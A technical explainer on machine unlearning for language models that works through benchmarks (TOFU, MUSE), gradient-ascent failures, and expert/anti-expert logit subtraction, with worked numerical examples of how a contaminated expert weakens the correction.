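# Comparing expert and anti-expert models to isolate unlearned content in language models

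## Unlearning and the model that never saw the data

Machine unlearning is an attempt to make a trained model behave as if it had never been trained on certain data. Language models learn to predict text, one small piece at a time, from enormous collections of writing. They can reproduce parts of that writing, such as a private person's details, pages of a copyrighted novel, or instructions for making a weapon. European data-protection law gives people a right to demand that their personal data be erased, and newspapers have sued AI developers over the use of their articles. Unlearning can also be useful when no one has been harmed. Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Divergence Decoding*, consider an analyst who wants to know how a model would have judged the economy before the 2008 financial crisis, which requires a model that has no knowledge of the crisis.

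One family of unlearning methods trains two helper models, an anti-expert on the unwanted data and an expert on other data. It treats the difference between their predictions as the part of the original model's ability that came from the unwanted data. Judging whether that is right requires a definition of successful unlearning.

### The retrained model as the standard

The target model is the trained model that needs correcting. The forget set is the part of its training data whose influence unlearning should remove, and the retain set is the part whose influence it should preserve. Unlearning succeeds if the target model ends up resembling the retrained model, which the developer would have obtained by training from scratch without the forget set. In *SoK*, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) express this goal as minimising the distance between the unlearned model's probability distribution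 over outputs and the retrained model's distribution, p*.

*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter definition. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so two retraining runs produce slightly different models. Exact unlearning therefore means that the unlearning procedure produces each possible model with the same probability as retraining would. Agreement between an unlearned model and a retrained one on a finite list of test prompts does not establish this.

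The standard asks for less than total ignorance. A model that never trained on a news article can still guess some of what the article reports, or have learned it from another article in the retain set. Unlearning should leave that much in place. (The standard fits less easily where a request names a fact or a skill and nobody can list the records behind it.)

Building the retrained model is impractical for almost everyone, because training one leading model takes millions of hours of processor time and removal requests arrive one after another. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks for her data to be removed, and Bob, who asks 31 days later. European law allows 30 days for each request, so the developer cannot combine them into one retraining. Outside auditors are in an even worse position because they have no access to proprietary training data, as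 *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) points out.

### Logits, softmax and the constant that drops out

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes one number for every token in its vocabulary. This number is the token's logit, and a higher logit means a likelier next token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Writing z(v | c) for the logit of token v after the text c:

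$$p(v \mid c) = \frac{e^{z(v \mid c)}}{\sum_{u} e^{z(u \mid c)}}$$

If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their softmax probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to every logit would multiply each exponential in the softmax by e⁵. This factor would cancel between the numerator and denominator, so the probabilities wouldn't change.

Taking logarithms makes the point in a more useful form:

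$$\log p(v \mid c) = z(v \mid c) - \log \sum_{u} e^{z(u \mid c)}$$

The last term depends on the text so far but is the same for every token. Logits are therefore log-probabilities plus a shared constant, as Merchant and Levy explain, and a method that adds and subtracts the logits of several models gives the same result with log-probabilities. Papers on helper models use both. The shared constant also means that only the differences between logits matter. Lowering one token's logit by 2 while leaving the others unchanged divides its odds by e², or about 7.4.

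### Fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

Developers first train a model on a very large, general body of text. They then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a smaller, chosen data set. Both stages usually use the same kind of loss, which is the average negative log-probability the model gives to each correct token. Each training step adjusts the model's weights, the numbers it learns, to reduce this loss.

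Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is an efficient way to fine-tune a model. It freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B is a tall, thin matrix and A is a short, wide one. For a matrix of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 8 adjusts about 66,000. Ren and colleagues stress that, because the original weights are frozen, an adapter used for unlearning can change what a model produces but does not remove anything from those weights.

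Fine-tuning also gives researchers a stand-in for the retrained model that takes less compute to produce. They start with a base model that has never trained on the forget set. They fine-tune one copy on both the forget and retain sets to create the target model, and a second copy on the retain set alone to serve as the retrained model. The two copies differ only in this last, short stage of training. These experiments test content that a model learned late and from one known source, so the results may not hold for content scattered through the original training. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), whose software framework *OpenUnlearning* now maintains the common benchmarks, concede that these set-ups may not reflect how models learn and unlearn in practice.

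### TOFU: invented authors

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, had the language model GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. Because the authors do not exist, no earlier training data can contain them. GPT-4's own training still influenced the first attempt, in which it gave most authors a birth year in the 1970s and filled their book titles with "echoes", "shadows" and "tides". The researchers then specified each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and other attributes in advance. After fine-tuning on the 4,000 questions, the model Llama-2-7B reproduced the reference answers almost completely, with its word-overlap score (ROUGE) rising from 0.36 to 0.98.

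The forget sets cover 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the data (2, 10 or 20 authors). Two numbers summarise the result.

Forget quality is calculated from the truth ratio. For each question about a forgotten author, the researchers divide the average probability the model gives to five wrong answers by the probability it gives to a reworded correct answer, adjusting for length. They reword the correct answer because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the original phrasing. If a model has learned that an invented author writes historical fiction, it will give "romance" a much lower probability than the correct answer, so the ratio will be small. Forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares the unlearned model's ratios with the retrained model's by measuring the largest gap between their cumulative distributions.

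A high p-value is the good outcome here, because above 0.05 the test does not detect a difference between the unlearned model and the retrained one. *UCD* plots the logarithm of the p-value, so its threshold is log 0.05 (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and Wilson, 2025). A model can fail by forgetting too little or too much, since either moves its truth ratios away from those of the retrained model. Failing to detect a difference is weaker than showing that none exists, especially on the smallest forget set, which has only 40 questions. Even on that set, none of the four baseline methods that Maini and colleagues tried reached 0.05.

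Model utility measures how well the model still performs after unlearning. It is the harmonic mean of nine scores, which come from applying three metrics (the probability of the correct answer, word overlap and truth ratio) to three sets of questions, about the invented authors the model should retain, real authors and general facts about the world. A single very low score sharply lowers a harmonic mean. For example, eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.80 but a harmonic mean of 0.08. Utility runs from 0 to 1, and unlearning succeeds on this measure if utility stays at its original level.

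Results from different years may not be directly comparable. Dorna and colleagues redefined the truth ratio as the correct answer's share of the combined probability of a correct and a wrong answer, so a higher value now means more knowledge. They also added newer Llama models and privacy tests.

### MUSE: news and books

MUSE uses real text. In its News part, Lee and colleagues divided BBC articles from after August 2023 at random into forget, retain and holdout sets; the target never trains on the holdout set. In its Books part, the forget set is the Harry Potter series and the retain set is a fan encyclopaedia about it. The benchmark measures four things on each:

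- Verbatim memorisation: the researchers give the model the opening of a forget-set passage and score the overlap between its continuation and the true one.
- Knowledge memorisation: they ask questions about the forget set and score the overlap with the right answers.
- Privacy leakage: they test whether an attacker could tell that the forget set was in the training data. The attack compares forget-set text with holdout text, using the probabilities of each passage's least likely tokens. The score is the percentage by which the attack's result on the unlearned model departs from its result on the retrained one. Success is a value near zero, within 5 per cent either way. A large negative value means too little forgetting and a large positive one too much.
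- Utility: they score answers to questions about the retain set, and higher is better.

MUSE also tracks what happens as forget sets grow and as requests pile up. Its main results include these:

| Model | Verbatim memorisation | Knowledge memorisation | Privacy leakage | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News: target | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| News: retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| News: gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
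| Books: target | 99.8 | 59.4 | −57.5 | 66.9 |
| Books: retrained | 14.3 | 28.9 | 0.0 | 74.5 |
| Books: gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | −25.0 | 0.0 |

The retrained model scores 33.1 on questions about news articles it never trained on, because some answers are guessable and the overlap score gives credit for shared words. An unlearned model that scores zero has therefore lost something it did not learn from the forget set. MUSE's stated ideal is to match the retrained model on every measure, but its tables mark lower memorisation scores as better, even when they fall below the retrained model's. Merchant and Levy instead report the distance from the retrained model's scores, which fits that ideal better.

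### What goes wrong when the loss goes up

Gradient ascent, shown in the table, is the simplest unlearning method. Training lowers the model's loss on the forget set, so raising that loss should undo what the model learned from it. On News, this method removed the forgotten content along with everything else. Suriyakumar and colleagues repeated the test on a larger model, Llama-2-13B, and again got zero for both kinds of memorisation and for utility. On Books, the model still fails the privacy test after gradient ascent, with a score of −25.0, so even a model that answers nothing correctly can reveal what it was trained on.

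One cause is that the loss has a lower bound but no upper bound. As the probability of a token approaches zero, its negative logarithm grows without limit, so the training has no endpoint. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) describes the resulting "catastrophic collapse", in which forget quality improves briefly, then falls along with utility, until the model outputs gibberish. Each step can shift the outputs by a constant amount, so the drift can grow in proportion to the number of steps.

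The method is also indiscriminate. Ren and colleagues imagine a forget set with a sentence about when the author of *Watermelon on the Moon* was born. Gradient ascent makes the title and the date less likely, but it does the same equally to "the author of" and "was born in", which the model needs in other text. Raising the loss also doesn't show the model what to produce instead.

Gradient ascent can also remove too little. According to *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026), a stability analysis, it often stalls or oscillates when the forget and retain data move the weights in similar directions, which damages retained abilities while removing little of what the model learned from the forget set.

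Adding a second term that keeps the loss on the retain set low helps somewhat. On MUSE News, it brought utility back to 27.3, half the retrained model's score. But Dorna and colleagues found that this method, called gradient difference, can badly overshoot on TOFU. It scored 0.97 on their forgetting scale, where higher means less remembered, compared with 0.31 for the retrained model. Its privacy score was 0.003, compared with 1 for the retrained model.

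Careful tuning can keep gradient ascent from collapsing the model. Merchant and Levy searched over learning rates and training lengths on TOFU, and their best gradient-ascent run kept a utility of 0.87, compared with 1.00 for the target model before unlearning. Its learning rate was a fifth of the one in MUSE. However, someone has to stop the process at the right point, and the privacy tests that would reveal overshooting require a retrained model for comparison, which isn't available outside a benchmark.

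### Experts and anti-experts

Helper models can be trained without pushing the loss up. In the method of Suriyakumar and colleagues, the developer starts with a small base model that has never trained on the forget set and fine-tunes two copies of it in the ordinary way, by lowering the loss. The anti-expert trains on the forget set, and the expert trains on the retain set. Neither has to be a good general model, and both can be much smaller than the target. The researchers propose helpers with 7 billion weights for a target with 70 billion.

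The target then generates text with both helpers running alongside it. At each token, the method takes the amount by which the anti-expert's logits exceed the expert's and subtracts a multiple of it from the target's logits. After a sentence from Harry Potter, the anti-expert will strongly favour the book's next word and the expert will not, so that word becomes less likely. After an unrelated sentence, the helpers should roughly agree, leaving the target's prediction almost unchanged.

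The names "expert" and "anti-expert" come from DExperts, a 2021 method for steering the text a model writes. An expert here is a complete language model that makes its own prediction for every token, unlike the experts in a mixture-of-experts network, which are components inside a single model that receive only the tokens a router sends them. Other papers use different names for the pair. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026), for example, uses "deletion assistant" and "compensation assistant" for two LoRA adapters that start from the deployed model rather than from a clean base.

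Subtracting logits does not change the target model's weights, so Ren and colleagues class it as suppression rather than removal. The target still contains the forget set's content, and anyone who runs it without the helper models can recover that content.

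## What the difference between the two models measures

Researchers first paired an expert with an anti-expert to stop a language model from writing toxic text. The two models only had to make its text less toxic. Unlearning aims to match a model retrained without the forget set, so the difference between the two models' predictions has to equal, at least roughly, the effect that the forget set had on the target model.

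### Steering away from toxic text

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, steered GPT-2 Large, an early model from OpenAI, without changing its weights. Their training data were public comments that human annotators had checked for toxicity. A comment counted as toxic if at least half of its annotators marked it so, and as non-toxic only if none did. This gave about 160,000 toxic comments and 1.4 million non-toxic ones. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on the toxic comments, to serve as the anti-expert, and another on the non-toxic comments, to serve as the expert. Both then ran alongside the target model, and one rule corrected its logits at every token:

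$$z_{\text{corrected}}(v \mid c) = z_T(v \mid c) - \alpha\,\big[z_A(v \mid c) - z_E(v \mid c)\big]$$

Here z_T, z_A and z_E are the logits that the target, the anti-expert and the expert give to token v after the same text c. The bracket is the model difference, and α is the strength, which Liu and colleagues set to 2.0. (They write the rule with a plus sign and the bracket reversed, which comes to the same thing.)

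The rule can catch toxicity that a list of banned words would miss. After "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", an anti-expert gives a higher probability to "her" than to "his". Neither word is offensive, but "her" leads towards a violent sentence, and the difference between the two models makes it less likely.

To test the method, the researchers took 10,000 harmless prompts and generated 25 short continuations of each. They measured how often an automatic classifier rated at least one of the 25 as toxic. They also measured perplexity, which is how poorly a larger language model predicts the text. Lower perplexity usually means more fluent text.

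| What generates the text | Probability of a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large alone | 0.520 | 25.5 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 0.464 | 40.6 |
| GPT-2 Large with the anti-expert only | 0.191 | 52.0 |
| GPT-2 Large with both helpers | 0.128 | 32.4 |

Generating text from the expert alone hardly reduced toxicity, even though the expert had trained on 1.4 million clean comments. Nearly all of the improvement came from contrasting it with the anti-expert. Human raters found a smaller effect than the classifier did. They judged the steered text less toxic than GPT-2's 10 per cent more often than they judged it more toxic, and they found the two equally fluent. Part of the gap probably comes from how the effect was measured, since the raters compared single continuations and the classifier score depends on the worst of 25.

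The third row of the table shows the results when the target replaces the expert in the formula. Toxicity still falls a lot, but fluency suffers, which Liu and colleagues attribute to a weaker contrast. The anti-expert has learned both toxicity and the style of online comments. An expert trained on comments shares that style, so the subtraction largely cancels the style and leaves the toxicity. The expert did not have to be perfectly clean for this purpose, and Liu and colleagues think it is impossible to obtain a language model free of social bias. In unlearning, however, any forget-set content left in the expert causes an error in the result.

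The strength also had no correct value in this experiment. The researchers chose 2.0 by weighing lost fluency against reduced toxicity, and someone with other priorities could reasonably have chosen 1 or 3.

### The forget-set contribution

In unlearning, the retrained model supplies the correct answer. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* uses this to define the quantity that an unlearning method should remove. For an answer y to a prompt c, the forget-set contribution is

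$$\Delta(y \mid c) = \log p(y \mid c,\ \text{all data}) - \log p(y \mid c,\ \text{retain set only})$$

The first term is the target model's log-probability for the answer and the second is the retrained model's. Subtracting the contribution from the target therefore gives

$$\log p(y \mid c,\ \text{all data}) - \Delta(y \mid c) = \log p(y \mid c,\ \text{retain set only})$$

This recovers the retrained model exactly, as long as both models give every answer a nonzero probability. It is true by definition and doesn't help compute Δ, but it turns unlearning into an estimation problem. A method works to the extent that it estimates Δ well.

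Suppose a question has three possible answers. The target gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30, and the retrained model would give 0.15, 0.25 and 0.60. The forget set's contribution to the first answer is log(0.60/0.15), or about 1.39, which means it made that answer four times as likely. Its contributions to the other two are about −0.92 and −0.69. Some contributions must be negative whenever others are positive, because both sets of probabilities sum to 1. Training on the forget set lowered the probability of the second and third answers, and correct unlearning has to restore it in the right proportions.

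Many unlearning methods skip this estimate and fix the model's final behaviour in advance. They might train the model to reply "I don't know" to any question about the forget set, or to spread its probability evenly over all answers. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* points out that either behaviour is correct only if the retrained model would do the same. That is unlikely for a question that general knowledge partly answers.

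If an estimate of Δ is too high by the same amount for every possible next token, softmax removes the error, so only errors that vary from token to token matter. The same paper proves that if these errors are never larger than ε, each corrected probability is within a factor of e^(2ε) of the retrained model's, or about 1.22 for ε = 0.1. The guarantee weakens over longer answers because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Errors of 0.1 at each of 20 tokens could change the probability of the whole answer by a factor of as much as about 55.

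There is also some noise in Δ itself, since a very small contribution may come from chance in training.

The difference between the expert and the anti-expert replaces Δ because computing Δ requires the retrained model. Suriyakumar and colleagues describe a case in which the substitution is exact. If the anti-expert is the target model, the expert is the retrained model and the strength is 1, the formula returns the retrained model's predictions. A developer who had the retrained model would not need the formula, so in practice the method uses models that take less compute to train. It assumes that they differ from each other in the same way as the target differs from the retrained model.

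How closely the helpers match the target and retrained models depends on their training data. For TOFU, Merchant and Levy train the anti-expert on the forget and retain sets together and the expert on the retain set alone, so the helpers' training data differs by the forget set, just as it does for the target and retrained models. For MUSE, they train the anti-expert on the forget set alone, as do Suriyakumar and colleagues. The difference between the helpers then reflects the anti-expert's lack of training on retained data as well as its training on the forget set.

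### The same rule as a product of probabilities

Written with probabilities, the formula is easier to interpret. Replacing each model's logits with log-probabilities plus a constant, and collecting the constants into a single term C(c), gives

$$\log p_{\text{corrected}}(v \mid c) = \log p_T(v \mid c) + \alpha\,\big[\log p_E(v \mid c) - \log p_A(v \mid c)\big] + C(c)$$

Taking the exponential of both sides turns the sums into products:

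$$p_{\text{corrected}}(v \mid c) \;\propto\; p_T(v \mid c)\left(\frac{p_E(v \mid c)}{p_A(v \mid c)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The symbol ∝ means that the right-hand side must still be divided by its sum over all tokens so that the probabilities add up to 1. Geoffrey Hinton called this kind of model, which multiplies the predictions of several models, a product of experts. An exact correction would multiply the target's probability by the ratio of the retrained model's probability to the target's, but the formula uses the ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's. Merchant and Levy compare this with importance sampling, a technique for studying a distribution that cannot be sampled directly. It takes samples from an available distribution and weights each one by how much likelier it is under the distribution being studied.

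There are three cases:

- If the ratio is near 1, the helpers agree about the token and its score barely changes, as in text unrelated to the forget set.
- If the ratio is below 1, the anti-expert gives the token more probability than the expert does, and its score falls.
- If the ratio is above 1, the expert gives the token more probability and its score rises. These tokens are the alternatives that the forget set had pushed down.

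After the final division, a token gains probability only if its ratio, raised to the power α, is above the average of this value across all tokens, weighted by the target's probabilities. A token with a ratio of exactly 1 can therefore lose probability when other tokens have higher ratios.

Ratios above 1 are particularly risky for rare tokens. Suppose the target gives a nonsensical token a probability of 0.0001, the expert gives it 0.001 and the anti-expert 0.000001. All three probabilities are very low, but the ratio of expert to anti-expert is 1,000. At strength 2 the formula multiplies the target's probability by a million, and the token becomes the most likely prediction. Liu and colleagues prevent this by discarding the target's least likely tokens before they apply the correction. In its TOFU experiments, *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* limits the correction to the 1 per cent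 of tokens with the highest target logits.

### A worked example

In a simple example, the vocabulary has three tokens: a name that the model should forget and two generic words, A and B. The anti-expert has learned the name, but the expert has not.

| Token | Target | Anti-expert | Expert | Expert / anti-expert | Corrected, strength 1 | Corrected, strength 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten name | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.127 | 0.368 |
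| Generic A | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.582 | 0.421 |
| Generic B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.291 | 0.211 |

At strength 1, the name's score is 0.70 × 0.25 = 0.175, and the generic words score 0.20 × 4 = 0.80 and 0.10 × 4 = 0.40. Dividing each score by their total, 1.375, gives the probabilities in the table. The name falls from the most likely token to the least likely. At strength 0.5, the formula uses the square roots of the ratios, which are 0.5, 2 and 2, and the name is the second most likely token, just behind the first generic word.

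Generic A remains twice as likely as generic B at both strengths. The expert and the anti-expert each assign the two equal probability, so their difference doesn't change the target's ratio between them. Correcting a large model is better in this respect than replacing it with a small clean one, because the large model keeps what it learned wherever the expert and anti-expert agree.

The three distributions don't determine the right strength. The correct strength is about 0.81 if the retrained model would give the name a probability of 0.20, and about 1.37 if it would give 0.05. Merchant and Levy tested different strengths on TOFU and compared the results with an actual retrained model, which scored 0.53 on a scale where higher scores mean more forgetting. Strength 0.5 scored 0.16, so the model still retained far too much. Strength 1.5 came close at 0.56 and kept the target's full utility.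 Strength 4 scored 0.83 and lowered utility from 1.00 to 0.82.

A correction that goes past the retrained model is also an error, as Merchant and Levy illustrate with a financial forecast. If the information available at the time justified a 20 per cent chance of recession, a model that has unlearned too much will put the chance below 20 per cent. This error is the opposite of hindsight, and it will also mislead an analyst who uses the model to test an old trading strategy.

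A method can make this kind of error and still score well on a benchmark. Merchant and Levy also tried a rule that uses only the order of the model differences and blocks the 20 tokens with the largest differences. Its combined score on TOFU was 0.85, higher than the retrained model's 0.78. But its forgetting score was 0.80, while the ordinary formula's score of 0.56 was much closer to the retrained model's 0.53. Someone who wants to suppress a text might prefer the blocking rule, but it gives a worse estimate of what the forget set contributed.

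Suriyakumar and colleagues tested a more cautious version of the formula, which sets every negative model difference to zero so that the helpers can lower a token's score but never raise it. In the worked example, this leaves the generic words' scores at 0.20 and 0.10 and lowers the name's to 0.175. Dividing each score by their total gives probabilities of 0.368 for the name and 0.421 and 0.211 for the generic words, the same as at strength 0.5. Even perfect helpers would not recover the retrained model this way, because the negative differences are also part of the forget set's effect, and without them the forgotten name would always stay somewhat too likely.

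### What the expert adds

The method needs an expert because the anti-expert also predicts ordinary text, and subtracting its logits alone would distort those predictions. Suppose that after "The capital of France is", the target, expert and anti-expert all give "Paris" a probability of 0.90 and two other words 0.06 and 0.04. Subtracting only the anti-expert's logits at strength 1 divides each probability by itself, so all three words end up at one third. Adding the expert's logits cancels the subtraction, and "Paris" stays at 0.90.

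*Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem in another way. It subtracts the logits of a single assistant model, which is trained to learn the forget set and to give every token the same probability on retained text. In the paper's example, the target model has to forget a biography of Isaac Newton. After "Isaac Newton was a famous", both models favour "physicist", so the subtraction makes that word less likely. After "Aristotle was a famous", the assistant gives every token the same probability, so subtracting its logits shifts all of the target's logits equally and doesn't change the prediction.

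This approach depends on the assistant's predictions staying flat on everything the target should keep, including subjects that appear in neither training set. Ji and colleagues expect this to be easy, since the assistant's training doesn't teach it those subjects, and they report no loss of utility on TOFU. But when Merchant and Levy applied the same method to a newer model, utility was 0.42, against 1.00 for the target. With two helper models, the predictions only have to match each other wherever the forget set is irrelevant; they don't have to be flat. Two ordinary models fine-tuned from the same starting point will often match there without special training.

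The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) classes both approaches as contrastive decoding, in which auxiliary models guide the text a main model generates. It notes that developers can easily reverse such a correction, but have to keep several models in memory and do extra computation whenever they generate text.

### From tokens to capabilities

Developers usually care about something larger than a token, such as whether a model's ability to answer questions about a person came from the forget set. They can ask the expert and the anti-expert the same questions and see which answers correctly.

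| Which helper succeeds | What this suggests | What it leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Only the anti-expert | The forget set supplies the ability. | The target may also have learned it from retained data that the expert failed to absorb. |
| Only the expert | The retain set supplies the ability, and the correction should protect it. | The forget set may support it too, if fine-tuning damaged the anti-expert's general skills. |
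| Both | The ability does not depend on the forget set alone. | Both data sets may teach it, the helpers may have started with it, the answer may be guessable, or the expert may be contaminated. |
| Neither | The helpers give little evidence either way. | The task may be too hard for small models, or may need facts from both data sets. |

The evidence for attribution is strongest when only the anti-expert answers correctly, and it is most convincing on TOFU. If the anti-expert gives an invented author's correct birthplace and the expert does not, the answer almost certainly came from the forget set. With real people and events, the expert could fail simply because it is smaller or was trained for less time.

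When only the expert succeeds, the anti-expert's failure may provide little information about the forget set. An anti-expert trained only on Harry Potter may answer a chemistry question badly because its training was narrow. The correction will then raise the probability of the right answer in the target model. This may be harmless or even improve the model, but the retrained model would not have had that gain.

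The corrected model can get a question wrong even when both helpers get it right, because the formula uses their probabilities, which a count of right answers ignores. Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and the target gives the right one a probability of 0.90. The anti-expert gives it 0.95 and the expert 0.55, so all three models answer correctly. At strength 1, the right answer's score is 0.90 × 0.55/0.95, or about 0.52, and the wrong answer's is 0.10 × 0.45/0.05 = 0.90. The corrected model therefore gives the right answer a probability of only 0.37 and chooses the wrong one. If the anti-expert's extra confidence came from the forget set, this is correct unlearning. If the anti-expert is simply more confident on all questions, the correction has removed something that the target should have kept.

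The two models can differ substantially even when both answer incorrectly. If the anti-expert gives the right answer a probability of 0.20 and the expert gives it 0.01, both may choose something else, but the anti-expert's probability is still 20 times higher. A test that records only right and wrong answers won't capture this useful evidence.

The expert and anti-expert can also both fail because a question needs one fact from the forget set and another from the retain set. An anti-expert trained only on the forget set lacks the retain-set fact, and the expert lacks the forget-set fact, while the target model has both. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) cites an argument by Thaker and colleagues that such questions are a weak point of current benchmarks. Benchmarks usually test forgotten and retained knowledge separately, which can overstate progress because realistic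 questions may combine the two.

Treating the model difference as the forget-set contribution therefore depends on four assumptions:

- The expert contains none of the forget set's content, because anything the helpers share cancels and stays in the target.
- The anti-expert is comparable to the expert in general ability, style and amount of training, so that the forget set accounts for the difference between them.
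- The forget and retain sets have little knowledge in common, so that each answer has one main source.
- The difference between the helpers carries over to the target, which may be much larger and may have learned the same content in another way.

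## When the expert still carries the forgotten content

The correction removes the right amount only if the expert learned nothing from the forget set. This is hard to arrange outside a benchmark, because an expert starts from a pretrained model whose training text may already include the book, article or personal details that a developer now wants to remove. Residual influence is forget-set content that remains in a model the developer believes to be free of it.

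Its effect follows from the formula. Let E* be a truly clean expert, and let r be the amount by which the actual expert's logits differ from those of E*:

$$z_E(v \mid c) = z_{E^*}(v \mid c) + r(v \mid c)$$

Substituting this into the correction gives

$$z_{\text{corrected}}(v \mid c) = z_T(v \mid c) - \alpha\,\big[z_A(v \mid c) - z_{E^*}(v \mid c)\big] + \alpha\, r(v \mid c)$$

The first two terms are the correction that a clean expert would produce. The last term is an error that puts some of the forgotten content back. Raising the strength α increases both the correction and the error.

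### Where residual influence comes from

Pretraining is one source of the forgotten content in the expert. If the base model was trained on the Harry Potter books, fine-tuning it on other text does not reliably remove what it learned from them. An anti-expert that starts from the same base also has this content, so much of what the two models learned about the books cancels in the subtraction. The difference then reflects only what the anti-expert gained from further training on the books.

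The retain set is another source of forgotten content, because it may contain copies, paraphrases or discussions of the forgotten material. In *Forgetting Similar Samples*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small language models on question-and-answer pairs and paraphrases of each pair, then used eight unlearning methods to remove only the original pairs. With nearly every method, the models still answered the paraphrased questions better than they had before fine-tuning. They also answered the original questions better than models that went through the same unlearning but never trained on paraphrases.

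The same researchers were able to retrain their image classifiers from scratch. After retraining, an attack that reconstructs training images from a model could no longer recover a deleted image if the training data held no near-copies of it. If near-copies remained, the attack still recovered something close to the deleted image.

Xu and colleagues conclude that even retraining can fall short of the definition of unlearning, which requires removing all of an example's influence. But if the retrained model is the standard, its behaviour is correct by definition, and any shortfall comes from a forget set that was too small. So whether an expert trained on near-copies is contaminated depends on the removal request. If a publisher wants one article removed, the expert may still learn from other articles about the same event. But when a person wants their home address removed, every document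 containing it belongs in the forget set, and an expert trained on any of them carries residual influence.

Finally, a developer without a clean model may make an expert by applying another unlearning method to a contaminated one. That method may leave some of the forgotten content in the model. It may also push the content below the level of a clean model, which makes r negative for the affected tokens, so the correction removes too much.

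### The worked example with a contaminated expert

In the earlier three-token example, the target assigned the forgotten name and two generic words probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and the anti-expert assigned them 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10. A clean expert, which assigned them 0.20, 0.40 and 0.40, reduced the name's probability to 0.127 at strength 1.

Suppose the expert has some knowledge of the name, and its probabilities are 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. The ratios of expert to anti-expert are 0.625, 2.5 and 2.5, so the scores at strength 1 are 0.4375, 0.50 and 0.25. Dividing by their total gives probabilities of 0.368, 0.421 and 0.211. The name is nearly three times as likely as it was with the clean expert.

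The odds of the name against either generic word are 8 to 1 in the anti-expert and 1 to 2 in the clean expert, a 16-fold difference. In the contaminated expert they are 2 to 1, only a 4-fold difference from the anti-expert. In logits, the gap halves from ln 16 to ln 4, so the correction is half as strong as it should be. Doubling the strength to 2 restores the clean result exactly, with probabilities of 0.127, 0.582 and 0.291.

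This repair works for one prompt, but the strength it requires varies across prompts. If residual influence cancels a share ρ of the clean difference, the developer has to divide the strength by 1 − ρ, and ρ varies because the expert may have seen one passage hundreds of times and another never. The table shows the corrected probability of the name for four levels of contamination. In each row, the generic words split the rest of the expert's probability equally.

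| Expert's probability for the name | Log-odds gap to the anti-expert | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (clean) | ln 16 | 0.127 | 0.009 | below 0.001 |
| 0.50 | ln 4 | 0.368 | 0.127 | 0.009 |
| 0.67 | ln 2 | 0.538 | 0.368 | 0.127 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |

No single strength gives 0.127 in every row. A strength of 2 corrects the second row, but it nearly eliminates the name where the expert was clean and leaves its probability far too high in the third row. In the last row, the expert and the anti-expert give the same probabilities, so their difference is zero and no strength has any effect. If the expert gave the name a probability of 0.90, higher than the anti-expert's, the correction at strength 1 would raise the name's probability from 0.70 to 0.84.

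A developer can't tell from the best strength alone whether an expert is contaminated. Merchant and Levy used experts that had never seen TOFU's forgotten authors, and the best strength was still above 1, at about 1.5 for helpers with 1 billion weights and 1.2 for helpers with 3 billion.

### The target as its own reference

The most extreme contamination occurs when the target itself takes the expert's place. Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, worked this way because they wanted to remove the books from Llama-2-7B and had no version of the model that had not read them. They trained the model further on the books to get what they call a reinforced model, which plays the part of the anti-expert. They then extrapolated in the opposite direction:

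$$z_{\text{generic}}(v \mid c) = z_T(v \mid c) - \alpha\,\big[z_A(v \mid c) - z_T(v \mid c)\big]$$

The result is meant to be a generic prediction, the one a model not trained on the books would have made. The bracketed term measures what a second round of training on the books adds to the logits, and the method assumes that the first round moved them in the same direction.

They got better results by keeping only the logits that had increased:

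$$z_{\text{generic}}(v \mid c) = z_T(v \mid c) - \alpha\,\max\big(0,\; z_A(v \mid c) - z_T(v \mid c)\big)$$

They reasoned that tokens whose logits rise during the extra training are the ones connected with the books, so only those rises are useful. A weakness of the clipped version is that adding a constant to all of the reinforced model's logits changes which differences are above zero, even though it doesn't change the model's predictions. Clipping differences in log-probabilities instead of raw logits avoids this problem, because the constant doesn't affect log-probabilities.

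Eldan and Russinovich describe two ways the difference fails. In the first, the model completes a sentence about Harry going to find one of his friends. The target may rank "Ron" first and "Hermione" second, while the reinforced model, which has had further training on the books, reverses them. Suppose the target gives "Ron" 0.60, "Hermione" 0.35 and a generic word 0.05, and the reinforced model gives them 0.35, 0.62 and 0.03. The clipped formula, applied to log-probabilities at strength 1, penalises only "Hermione", and "Ron" rises from 0.60 to 0.71. At strength 5, the value Eldan and Russinovich used, "Ron" rises to 0.90. A correct method would lower both names, since both come from the books.

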